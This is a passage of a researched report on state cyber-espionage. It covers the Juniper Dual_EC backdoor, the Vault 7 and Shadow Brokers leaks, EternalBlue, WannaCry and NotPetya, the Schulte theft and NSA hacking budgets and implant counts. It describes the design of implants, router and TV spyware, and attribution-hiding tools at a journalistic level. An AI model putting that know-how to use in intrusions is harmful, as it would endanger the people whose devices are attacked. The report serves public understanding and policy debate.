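The Juniper intruder could replace Q with a point whose key he already had, so he did not need to steal the original key. Debates about such backdoors usually concern whether the owner can keep that key secret. Customers could not have detected the change by testing, because a point with a known key looks just like a random one and the altered firewalls' output looked like that of unaltered ones. The change would also have immediately cut off access for anyone who had been relying on the original Q.

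An intruder who can edit source code can insert his own backdoor, as the login password shows. But that password gave access to one device at a time, and using it left a small record in the device's logs unless the intruder erased it. To decrypt traffic passively and without detection on a clean version of ScreenOS, he would have had to make something like Juniper's first four changes himself, with a much greater risk that someone would notice. With Dual_EC already in place, he only had to replace a constant. American agencies were among Juniper's customers, so the government that had promoted the generator was also at risk. No victim apart from Juniper has come forward, and Juniper told customers that they had no way to check whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

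Simple changes could have prevented this. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson suggested having the generator drop about half the bits of each output instead of 16, which would have left far too many possibilities to try. Checkoway and colleagues recommend scrambling random numbers before sending them as nonces, or using separate generators for nonces and keys.

### Crypto AG and the NIST curves

The NSA had to persuade standards bodies and companies to adopt its Dual_EC design. In an older operation, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the purchase in February 2020. The company sold rigged machines to governments around the world, which let the agencies read those governments' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s,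 and the CIA stayed until 2018. Ownership let the agencies control the design and choose which customers got the weak versions, but this only affected buyers of Crypto AG machines.

Not everything the NSA gave NIST turned out to be suspicious. Dual_EC uses P-256, one of a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Much of the internet uses these curves for ordinary encryption and signatures. The NSA supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate them, without explaining where the numbers came from. Some people feared that the agency had tried huge numbers of seeds until it found curves with a weakness only it knew about.

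On 16 October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's AI model Claude had traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that started from the date and time. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. The P-256 seed dates from 16 August 1997.

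This makes a backdoor in the curves much less plausible, because it leaves the NSA very little choice. Even if the agency could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves for each, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the curves needed about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. However, the procedure produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda does not know why the NSA skipped the others.

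The finding does not make Dual_EC more trustworthy, because the algorithm's weakness is in the point Q rather than the curve. The NSA has never shown how it chose Q.

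## The leaked toolkits: CIA files in Vault 7 and NSA files from the Shadow Brokers

Only someone who knew a secret number could use the suspected backdoor in Dual_EC, whereas an ordinary exploit works for anyone who has a copy. From August 2016 the Shadow Brokers published working NSA exploits, and from March 2017 WikiLeaks published the CIA's notes on its own tools. North Korea and Russia soon used one of the NSA exploits, EternalBlue, in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

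### How a toolkit divides the work

A state's hacking toolkit usually has four kinds of parts:

- an exploit, which gets the operator's code onto the device;
- an implant, which stays there and collects data;
- a control server, which sends the implant orders and receives what it collects;
- programs that disguise the code and its traffic, so that investigators cannot tell who wrote it.

As with FOXACID, developers can replace one part without rewriting the others. But if they use the same part in many tools, an investigator who recognizes it in one tool can find the other tools.

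In February 2015, a few days after Kaspersky exposed the NSA's Equation Group, CIA staff began an internal discussion titled "What did Equation do wrong, and how can we avoid doing the same?" SecurityWeek's *Vault 7 Leak Shows CIA Learned From NSA Mistakes* reports that one participant thought shared code had done the most to give the group away, followed by the way it had acquired and used the domains of its control servers. Another participant, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *NSA and CIA may be behind Equation cyber group*, explained that the NSA's tools all used the same encryption code because developers had made mistakes with encryption, so the agency's cryptographers had approved a single library and told everyone to use it. The rule presumably made the encryption safer, but it also helped investigators link the tools to one another.

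### Phones and the encrypted messaging apps

The first Vault 7 files included notes on taking over iPhones and Android phones. A phone's operating system isolates apps from one another, so an attacker generally needs several exploits in sequence, such as one to run code in the browser and another to escape the browser and control the device. Some of the CIA's iPhone tools also required physical access, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out.

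As far as the files show, the CIA had not broken Signal or WhatsApp. Many news reports said that it could "bypass" the apps' encryption, which readers could easily misunderstand. The Intercept's *The CIA Didn't Break Signal or WhatsApp, Despite What You've Heard* (2017) explained that the CIA could in some cases take control of an entire phone and collect messages before the app encrypted them, along with everything else on the device. The New York Times deleted a misleading tweet and changed its article. BGR reported that researchers who searched the files with automated tools found no mention of any popular encrypted messaging app. EFF also saw no sign that anyone had broken the apps' encryption.

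If the CIA could break Signal's encryption, it could read the messages of every user whose traffic crossed a tapped cable, and nobody would notice. Encryption still forces it to hack phones to read messages, which means choosing its targets, using up exploits on them and risking discovery each time.

### Home routers and televisions

CherryBlossom replaced the firmware of wireless routers. WikiLeaks attributed it to the CIA and the Stanford Research Institute, according to bit-tech's *WikiLeaks details alleged CIA router-hacking CherryBlossom programme*. The operator needed a supported model and a way to install the new firmware. Some routers accept an upgrade over their own wireless link, so the operator didn't need physical access to them. The manual, which contains references to August 2012, covers models from at least ten makers, including Asus, Belkin, Linksys and Netgear.

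An altered router, called a "FlyTrap", reported its status to a control server named CherryTree, which replied with a set of instructions called a "Mission". The router could then monitor its users' traffic or redirect their browsers to a site the CIA chose. All the traffic in a home passes through the router, so the CIA would be a true man in the middle and would not have to win a race as QUANTUM does. The developers had to adapt the firmware to each router model, so SiliconANGLE (2017) went too far in concluding that "no router would be safe". But the method would suit an attack on a company's engineer, because the company's security team rarely looks at engineers' home routers.

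Weeping Angel, which the CIA developed with Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, turned a Samsung television into a listening device. When the first files came out, The Intercept's *WikiLeaks Dump Shows CIA Could Turn Smart TVs into Listening Devices* (2017) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies could infect a set remotely. The user guide, which WikiLeaks published later, describes installation from a USB stick, according to HotHardware's *WikiLeaks Exposes 'Weeping Angel' CIA Tool That Spies On Samsung Smart Televisions*, so someone needed physical access to the television. To collect the recordings, an operator had to return with another USB stick or set up a Wi-Fi hotspot within range.

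The implant had a "Fake-Off" mode, in which the screen went dark but the microphone kept recording. According to Consumer Reports' *A Closer Look at the TVs From the CIA 'Vault 7' Hack*, it ran on only three firmware versions, from 2012 and 2013. Later versions apparently blocked it, although the CIA had found a way to stop a set from updating itself. A blue light on the back of the television stayed on in Fake-Off mode, and the developers' to-do list still included turning it off and capturing video from the camera.

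### Hiding the connection and the author

HIVE concealed the CIA's link to its implants by routing their traffic through rented commercial servers that hosted harmless websites. Ordinary visitors would see only the websites. INCIBE's *Vault 8, the new Wikileaks leak on CIA spy tools* explains that the servers passed the implants' traffic through a VPN to a hidden server named Blot. The implants identified themselves with digital certificates in the names of existing organizations, which could mislead an administrator who examined the connection. Three examples in the source code used the name of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, according to Help Net Security's *Vault 8*.

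Marble scrambled error messages and other readable text in a program, which can reveal the author's language or connect one tool with another. It could choose the scrambling method at random so that different tools would not share a recognizable pattern. SecurityWeek's *WikiLeaks Releases CIA Tool Used to Impede Malware Attribution* reports that the release included 676 source files and a program for undoing the scrambling. Version 1.0 dated from 2015.

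WikiLeaks found test examples in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi, and suggested that the CIA could use them to blame its attacks on other countries. The experts interviewed in CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what's in its latest CIA leak* doubted this. Much of the foreign text was gibberish that could confuse an antivirus program but not a person who spoke the language. An analyst with enough samples could also recognize a pattern in the scrambling. Jonathan Nichols, a security researcher, thought an agency planning a false flag would do better to hire programmers who worked in the foreign language. Marble is poor evidence that the CIA ran false-flag operations, though the agency may have run them by other means.

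### Symantec's match with real intrusions

In a press release published on Common Dreams, WikiLeaks said it had removed tens of thousands of CIA targets and attack machines from the first batch of files. Readers could therefore learn from the files how the tools worked, but little about whom the CIA had used them against. Symantec could supply some of the missing information because since 2014 it had been tracking a group of hackers it called Longhorn.

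One Vault 7 document is a log of changes to a program named Fluxwire. Symantec's *Longhorn* compares it with samples of Corentry, one of the group's implants:

| Version | Date in the CIA's log | Date when Longhorn's sample was compiled |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0.0 | 23 August 2013 | 23 August 2013 |
| 3.1.0 | 20 February 2014 | 21 February 2014 |
| 3.1.1 | 14 May 2014 | 15 May 2014 |
| 3.2.1 | 18 August 2014 | 3 September 2014 |
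| 3.3.0 | 25 February 2015 | 25 February 2015 |

The last sample had no version number, but the developers had switched to Microsoft's compiler to build it, and the CIA's log records the same switch for version 3.3.0. Longhorn's tools also followed the CIA's written rules on encryption and erasing files. These matches can hardly be a coincidence, and they are much better evidence of real use than a manual is.

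Symantec found 40 targets in at least 16 countries in the Middle East, Europe, Asia and Africa. The targets included governments and organizations in finance, telecommunications, energy, aerospace and information technology. The operators set up each implant for its target in advance, usually with its own control domain, and in at least one case they already knew the target's network. The implants made contact only at chosen times and limited how much data they sent. The group once infected a computer in the United States but started an uninstaller within hours, so the infection may have been a mistake.

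### The Cisco switch flaw

WikiLeaks did not publish the CIA's exploits for Cisco equipment, but Cisco's researchers found a serious flaw by studying the documents it did publish. *The Wikileaks Vault 7 Leak* (Ciccarone, 2017) reports what Cisco learned from the CIA's test logs about malware for its routers and switches. Once installed, the malware could copy data, redirect web traffic, insert code into web pages and run commands without recording them in the device's log. The developers tested it extensively, apparently to make sure it would not crash the device and attract attention.

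On 17 March 2017, ten days after the leak, Cisco warned of a flaw in the code that its switches use to manage one another in groups. An attacker who could reach a switch through telnet could take it over without a password. The flaw affected 318 models, according to Bitdefender's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Affecting 318 Cisco Switches*. Cisco had no software fix at first and told customers to turn telnet off. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-006* (2017) noted on 11 May, 55 days after the warning, that an update was available. During that time, attackers knew which code contained the flaw. Cisco later added information on public exploitation to its advisory, according to AusCERT's *ESB 2017.0727.3* (2017).

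WikiLeaks offered to give technology companies details of the exploits so they could fix their products. SecurityWeek reported that many companies did not accept WikiLeaks' conditions, and American officials hinted that using the leaked information could have legal consequences.

### What the Shadow Brokers released

The first Shadow Brokers archive contained exploits for firewalls, scripts for installing implants, and settings for control servers. One exploit, EXTRABACON, used a flaw unknown to Cisco. It let an attacker who could already send management messages to certain Cisco firewalls log in without a password. The group asked for a million bitcoins, then worth about $576 million, for a second archive. Kaspersky called the price ridiculous, and such a high price suggests that money was not the group's main purpose.

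The April 2017 release was far more dangerous because it contained exploits for Windows. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how an old version of SMB, the protocol Windows computers use to share files and printers, handled certain messages. An attacker who could reach the service could run code without a password or any action by the user. The release also included DoublePulsar, a small implant that EternalBlue could install to load further programs.

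The same release contained NSA slides and working files on EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks in the Middle East to the SWIFT payment network. Smaller banks often use a company like this, called a service bureau, instead of running their own connection. An agency that breaks into one bureau can therefore watch payments at many banks, much as GCHQ hoped to reach many phone operators through Belgacom's roaming hub. The files listed the company's computers and included scripts for searching databases of SWIFT messages.

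EastNets denied that anyone had broken in and said the published pictures showed outdated pages from an internal server it had retired in 2013. This does little to refute the files, which also date from 2013. SWIFT said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to its own network. That could be true even if the files are genuine, because the NSA's target was EastNets, which connected banks to SWIFT.

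### The evidence that the tools were the NSA's

Many of the leaked tools had names that had already appeared in Snowden's documents. Symantec's *Equation* (2016) pointed out that this did not prove where the tools came from, because a forger could have copied the names.

Kaspersky instead compared the leaked code with the Equation Group's malware. That malware used two ciphers, RC5 and RC6, that repeatedly add a fixed number, 9E3779B9 in hexadecimal. The group's programs subtracted 61C88647, which gives the same result in 32-bit arithmetic because the two numbers add up to 2³². Kaspersky's *Rare implementation of RC5/RC6 in 'ShadowBrokers' dump connects them to Equation malware* reports that more than 300 leaked files used the same subtraction, which its researchers had previously seen only in Equation malware. A reader commented under the article that GCC, a widely used compiler, makes this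 substitution automatically to save space. If so, the subtraction is a much weaker clue than Kaspersky thought, though the researchers said the rest of the cipher code matched too.

The tracking string that The Intercept matched to an unpublished NSA manual is better evidence. It belongs to a tool called SECONDDATE, and the archive held 47 files with related names, including source code and instructions. In Snowden's documents, SECONDDATE is part of a system for attacking people on a wireless network. The operator has to be within radio range, but can use an antenna mounted on a drone.

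The CIA's discussion of Equation also connects Equation to the NSA. One participant wrote that the name covered a collection of tools rather than one group, "mostly TAO some IOC". TAO was the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, and IOC was the CIA's Information Operations Center, so some of the tools that Kaspersky attributed to Equation may have come from the CIA.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

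Microsoft fixed the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March 2017, exactly a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, The Washington Post reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning of the theft. Former employees told the newspaper that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years. One said that using it was "like fishing with dynamite" because it produced so much intelligence.

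The warning protected only people who installed the update. On 12 May 2017, 59 days after the fix, the WannaCry worm began using EternalBlue to spread between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and estimated that they had canceled more than 19,000 appointments. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins limited the harm by registering a web address that he found in the code, which turned out to stop new infections. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

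NotPetya followed on 27 June. The same governments concluded that Russian military hackers had put it into an update for a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion.

NotPetya spread only partly through the NSA's exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log into others, so it could infect even computers that had Microsoft's update. But one unpatched computer could be enough to start the spread inside a company.

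### Chinese groups already had copies

Others could also get the NSA's tools without the leak. In February 2021 the Israeli security firm Check Point reported that the Chinese hacking group APT31 had copied an Equation Group exploit for Windows by 2014, at least two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The copy, which Check Point named Jian, gave an attacker who already had access to a computer full control of it.

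Check Point based its conclusion on details in the code that two developers were unlikely to have produced independently. It thought APT31 might have captured the exploit during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that both were monitoring. The group might also have taken it from the NSA's attack servers. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, after the American defense company Lockheed Martin reported an exploit for it. This suggests that the Chinese group had used the NSA's exploit against an American target.

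In a similar case, Symantec reported in 2019 that another Chinese group, Buckeye, was using a variant of DoublePulsar by March 2016, a year before the public could download it. Using an exploit means sending it to the target's network, where a capable target may record it.

### Whether to keep a flaw or disclose it

The American government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The process dates from 2010, but a White House official acknowledged in 2014 that agencies had not followed it fully. The White House published the rules in November 2017, after WannaCry and NotPetya. Rob Joyce, the former head of TAO, was then its cybersecurity coordinator. In outline, the process works like this:

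1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. Other departments say whether the flaw matters to them, as a tool or as a danger.
3. A board with members from the intelligence agencies and civilian departments, such as Commerce and Treasury, decides whether to disclose it. If the members disagree, they vote.
4. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision within a year.

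The rules exempt flaws that an agency has agreed with a seller or foreign partner not to reveal, and agencies buy some of their exploits.

People who favor keeping software flaws secret argue that intelligence agencies cannot work without them, and that a rival probably has different ones. A 2017 RAND study of about 200 zero-day exploits supports the second claim. It found that outsiders discovered only 5.7 percent of the flaws within a year, and that an exploit lasted almost seven years on average. A government that disclosed all its flaws would lose its own access without much reducing its rivals' access.

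The case for disclosure is that Americans use the same software as the NSA's targets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft of EternalBlue to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated in 2017 that others rediscover 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year, about three times RAND's figure. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within five years would be about 25 percent at RAND's rate and 56 percent at a rate of 15 percent. Neither estimate includes the risk that a rival steals the exploit or captures it in use, which is how others obtained these tools.

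In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws it had put through its review, but not how long it had used them first. A percentage also gives EternalBlue the same weight as a minor bug. An official report released in 2025 gave the first yearly count, 39 disclosures in 2023, but not the number of flaws the agencies kept. Keeping EternalBlue secret for five years looks hard to justify in hindsight. Because it gave access to so many computers, the flaw was very valuable to the NSA but also unusually dangerous to everyone else.

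### How the CIA lost its tools

The Department of Justice's account of Joshua Schulte's theft shows that the CIA's safeguards were easy to get around. The CIA moved him to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his powers as a temporary administrator to give himself back control of a project he had left. His managers noticed, warned him and took administrator rights away from the developers, but he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. According to the department, he used that session on the evening of 20 April to restore his access, copy the backups, return the system to its earlier state and delete hundreds of log files.

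The CIA's task force called day-to-day security "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords, there were no effective controls on copying data to removable disks, and most of the sensitive tools were open to people who did not need them. The unit had prioritized building tools over protecting them, and had no plans for limiting the damage if they leaked. Yet the network met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

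A separate folder named Gold held the finished versions of the tools and was better protected. The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks had published older material when Gold contained newer, easier-to-use versions. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive. The task force's assessment dates from October 2017, before Schulte's trials, at which the government argued that he had taken the unit's entire development archives.

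Officials and outsiders disagree about how much harm the Vault 7 leak did. The Department of Justice said it had cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, and a former senior CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor" at trial. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leak largely inconsequential because most of the files were manuals for old tools. Both views could be right, since even an old manual can help an antivirus company recognize an implant the CIA still uses, which the agency would then have to replace.

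Schulte's first trial, in 2020, ended without a verdict on the main charges. A second jury convicted him of the theft and the leak in July 2022, and a third convicted him of child pornography offenses in 2023. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for all these crimes. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called it the longest sentence yet for disclosing defense secrets in a case other than traditional spying.

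### The unsolved loss at the NSA

Nobody has been charged with giving the NSA's tools to the Shadow Brokers. Investigators considered at least two possible sources, employees or contractors who had taken classified files home. One was Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded about 50 terabytes of data over two decades and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. Prosecutors never accused him of passing anything on, and the Shadow Brokers kept posting messages after his arrest in August 2016.

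The other was a TAO developer, Nghia Pho, who worked on NSA tools on his home computer near Baltimore. The computer ran Kaspersky's antivirus program, which recognized the Equation Group's software and sent an archive of it to the company. Kaspersky dated this to between September and November 2014, according to emptywheel's *Kaspersky's Carrot-and-Stick TAO Compromise Incident Report* (2017). Kaspersky said it deleted the archive. The newest Shadow Brokers file is from October 2013, so the dates do not rule out a connection, but no public evidence establishes one.

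Schneier pointed out in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?* that a forgotten copy on a staging server could explain the first files but not the slides released in April 2017. The first files included a directory of scripts, the sort of thing TAO's hackers would keep on such a machine. A September 2016 Reuters report, listed in CCDCOE's entry on the case, said investigators were examining whether an NSA operative had left the tools on an outside computer about three years earlier. According to Reuters' sources, the operative admitted the mistake soon afterwards. The NSA then watched for signs that anyone else was using the tools, but it did not warn the companies whose firewalls the tools could break into.

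## Budgets, staff and numbers of operations

The exploits that the Shadow Brokers published came from a hacking program with its own line in the federal budget. On 29 August 2013 The Washington Post published extracts from the intelligence agencies' secret budget request to Congress for fiscal year 2013, which Snowden had supplied. They show what the NSA planned to spend on hacking, how many people it employed for it and how many implants it expected to have, and nothing as detailed has become public since.

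### The 2013 request

The budget request was for $52.6 billion, spread over 16 agencies. Gellman and Miller (2013) reported in *Revealed* that the CIA had the largest share, $14.7 billion or 28 percent. The Blaze (2013) lists $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites. The NSA's total was no great surprise, because a press estimate had already put it at about $10 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post*. The new information was the individual program lines and the size of the workforce.

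The agencies received less than they had asked for. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, shows that Congress approved $52.7 billion for the National Intelligence Program and that automatic cuts then reduced this to $49.0 billion. The separate Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces, received another $18.6 billion. Some of the NSA's hacking also drew on the military program, so $10.8 billion understates what the agency had to spend.

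### GENIE

The GENIE project funded TAO's work breaking into devices and keeping implants in them. NSA's *Computer Network Operations GENIE*, the project's pages in the budget, lists a request for $651.7 million, about 6 percent of the agency's total request. The money covered implants for routers, switches and firewalls from several makers, the covert servers that controlled them, and field operations for targets that TAO could not reach remotely. A $5.5 million increase went to testing implants against antivirus programs before TAO used them.

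The pages also describe a technique called "shaping", which combines hacking with cable tapping. An implant on a router sends the traffic the NSA wants past one of the agency's passive sensors, which collects it. TAO then doesn't have to bring large amounts of data back through its covert servers, where each transfer increases the risk of exposure.

A further $25.1 million was for "additional covert purchases of software vulnerabilities". The document lists this as an increase on the previous year, so the NSA's total budget for buying flaws was probably larger, though news reports often treat the figure as the whole budget. It is hard to say how many flaws the money bought. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect AI models from theft, uses $500,000 as an example of what an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost, and at that price the increase would have bought about 50. The project to influence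 commercial products and encryption standards had roughly ten times as much money as this increase.

### How many implants, and how many in use

The number of implants grew very quickly. These figures come from the budget pages, from Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, and, for 2004, from The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware*:

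| | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants | 100–150 | 21,252 | 68,975 | 85,000–96,000 |
| Implants in full use | – | – | 8,448 | 9,000–10,000 |
| Implants cited in intelligence reports | – | – | – | 750–800 |
| Staff positions | – | – | 1,566 | 1,870 |
| Budget | – | – | $615.2 million | $651.7 million |

The last total the NSA is known to have reached is 68,975 implants. The budget pages give a goal of 85,000 to 96,000 for 2013, but the published files do not show whether TAO met it. The Intercept nevertheless wrote in 2014 that the agency had "already deployed" between 85,000 and 100,000. QUANTUMINSERT, the NSA's best-known method of infecting browsers, accounted for only 300 implants in 2010.

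In 2011 GENIE made full use of only 12 percent of its implants. It had 1,566 staff positions that year, or one for every 44 implants. The staff of 1,870 that Gellman and Nakashima cite alongside the 12 percent is the number requested for 2013. An operator had to take remote control of a machine, look around, decide what to copy and avoid alerting the owner, and could do this on only a few machines at once. The Intercept quotes an NSA presentation from August 2009 that describes the same limit: "Human 'drivers' limit ability for large-scale exploitation".

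A shortage of staff is probably only part of the reason some implants went unused. TAO also placed some to keep access for later, which an intelligence official compared to leaving a window unlocked so that "you can get back in when you want to". Still, the NSA evidently had many more ways into networks than people to exploit them.

### TURBINE

The NSA set out to automate its operators' work. TURBINE, the system that triggered QUANTUM attacks, was also meant to control implants in groups. An analyst could ask for "all details about application X" without knowing where the program kept its files. A component called the Expert System would select the tools and configure the implants. In one document, the NSA predicted that it would go from managing hundreds of implants to "potentially millions".

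TURBINE had been running in some form since at least July 2010, and in 2013 the NSA requested $67.6 million for Owning the Net, the wider program that included it. But TURBINE had not removed the bottleneck by then. Most implants were still idle in 2011, and under the 2013 plan the share in full use would fall slightly, to between 10 and 11 percent. The NSA's target for 2013 was also below 100,000 implants, far short of millions.

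Automated collection also does little to help analysts read the results. The plan for 2013 projected that fewer than one implant in a hundred would contribute to an intelligence report. The NSA also had difficulty using the email it collected from Huawei and from Yahoo mailboxes.

Outside experts were more worried about control. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how anyone could know that an automated system in the internet's backbone was "only targeting who the NSA wants". Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure said that an implant can make the infected computer more vulnerable to other attackers.

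### What an implant cost

Dividing GENIE's 2011 budget by the number of implants gives an average cost:

$615.2 million ÷ 68,975 ≈ $8,900

The average is about $73,000 for the implants in full use and over $800,000 for those projected in the 2013 plan to be cited in reports.

These averages differ from the cost of one more intrusion, because most of the money paid for staff, servers and tools that served every operation, and implants placed in one year could keep working in the next. The NSA planned to increase GENIE's budget by $15.6 million, or 2 percent, between 2012 and 2013, while raising its target for implants by 13 percent, or about 10,000. That is only about $1,500 for each extra implant. According to RAND, a state that already has the tools and infrastructure can carry out its next attack for much less than the full cost of developing it. A company that tries to be too expensive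 to attack should therefore compare its defenses with the cost of the next operation, although it can't know that cost.

The averages can also understate the cost of difficult targets, because tens of thousands of ordinary routers and computers pull them down. A closely guarded target may require a new exploit, an agent on the premises and months of a skilled operator's time. The budget does not show how much TAO spent on its hardest cases.

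### The 231 operations

The budget also records that American intelligence services carried out 231 "offensive cyber-operations" in 2011. Nearly three-quarters were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China, North Korea and the spread of nuclear weapons.

The implant totals show that 231 can't be the number of times the agencies broke into something that year. A presidential directive of October 2012 defines offensive operations as ones that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers. If the word has the same meaning in the budget, as seems likely, the 231 operations were sabotage or interference, and the NSA counted its spying separately as "exploitation". RAND cites the 231 as evidence of the scale of state hacking but leaves out the word "offensive". The figure is good evidence of how often the United States was prepared to interfere with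 other countries' computers, but little evidence of how often it stole information.

### What the partners contributed

Much less is known about the British budget. Britain publishes only a combined total for GCHQ, MI5 and MI6. In August 2013 the Guardian reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years, which gave the Americans some influence over British priorities.

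According to the documents, the implant network operated from Fort Meade and from listening bases at Menwith Hill in England and Misawa in Japan. By 2010, at least five QUANTUM variants were working at Menwith Hill, which the NSA runs in close cooperation with GCHQ. The Intercept reported that GCHQ had helped build three variants into its own surveillance system, INSENSER, and had tested two more.

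In 2010 a representative of one of GCHQ's units told a telecommunications standards committee that active hacking for surveillance "may be illegal" under British law. In April 2013 GCHQ was still reluctant to take part in deploying QUANTUM because of "legal/policy restrictions", although it had by then been inside Belgacom's network for at least two years. The NSA marked many of its files on implants for sharing with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but the leaked files included no implant totals or hacking budgets for those countries.

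### What is public today

The American government still publishes the totals for its national and military intelligence programs. ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) gives $73.3 billion for the national program. The military program's $27.8 billion brought the total to $101.1 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2013. Consumer prices rose by more than a third in the same period, so most of the increase was inflation.

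The largest recent change is in the Military Intelligence Program. Congress provided $30.9 billion for it in fiscal year 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War requested $50.0 billion for 2027, 62 percent more, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The 2027 request for the National Intelligence Program is $81.9 billion, the same as the 2026 request, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026).

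Neither office explains what the money is for. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* notes that the government has never released totals for individual agencies. If the NSA still received 21 percent of the national program's budget, it would have had about $15 billion in 2025, but its share may have changed a lot since 2013. The budget of GENIE's successor, the number of TAO's hackers and implants, the number of offensive operations and the spending on software flaws are secret again.

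The closest thing to a current budget figure for hacking comes from the U.S. military, whose hacking force, Cyber Command, works beside the NSA and uses some of its tools. The 2027 defense budget request includes $7.7 billion for "cyberspace operations", according to the trade news site MeriTalk. RAND put the 2020 figure at $3.7 billion or more, so spending may have doubled, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Both probably include defensive work, and neither measures the NSA's spying.

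Cyber Command is also trying to automate more of its work. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports a request for $138 million, which implies that the previous year's AI budget was about $5 million. The money is for offensive operations as well as defense and surveillance. TURBINE was supposed to relieve operators of routine decisions in 2010, and today's AI agents could take over much more of the skilled work. If they do, staff numbers will limit the number of operations much less than they did in 2011.

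Officials have become a little more open about the operations. In 2013 the Obama administration would not acknowledge any of them. In a 2026 statement, the head of U.S. Cyber Command mentioned cyber operations in South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific, but did not say how many there were or what their targets were.

### Chinese accusations since 2022

Since the leaks ended, most new claims about NSA intrusions have come from the Chinese government. Two of these claims, besides those about Huawei and Harbin, included technical detail.

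On 5 September 2022 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused TAO of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defense research. They said TAO had used 41 tools, among them FOXACID and SECONDDATE, and had hidden behind 54 intermediary machines in 17 countries. They offered three main kinds of evidence:

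- Sixteen of the tools were identical to ones the Shadow Brokers had published, and 23 more were 97 percent similar.
- About 98 percent of the activity took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in Beijing, which is daytime on the American east coast, and it stopped on American holidays.
- An operator's failed command produced an error message that revealed the name of a directory, which the investigators connected with TAO.

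The identical tools are weak evidence for any attack after their publication, because anyone could have downloaded them. The 23 altered tools are more interesting, since someone had continued to develop them, but a skilled outsider could have done that too. Working hours are easy to fake. The error message would be a better clue if outsiders could examine the original logs.

The second accusation, on 19 October 2025, concerned the National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, which keeps and broadcasts China's standard time. The Ministry of State Security said that from March 2022 the NSA had exploited a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to take data from employees' phones. According to the ministry, the NSA used stolen passwords to get into the center's computers from April 2023, and deployed a new platform with 42 tools between August 2023 and June 2024. China's national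 computer emergency team published an analysis that compared some of the code with DanderSpritz, an NSA control program from the Shadow Brokers' files. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in the university's case, because DanderSpritz had been public since 2017.

If the account is true, the NSA was still starting with employees' private devices and using their passwords to reach the systems it wanted, as its analyst had recommended in 2012. The budget shows that China was one of the agency's main targets and that TAO had the means, so it would be surprising if the NSA had made no such attempts, but this does not confirm the details of the accusations. The NSA has not confirmed either intrusion, and no security company outside China appears to have verified them. The Chinese government also had a political reason to publish the accusations, since the US government regularly accuses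 Chinese state hackers of breaking into American networks.

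## How technology companies changed their security after 2013

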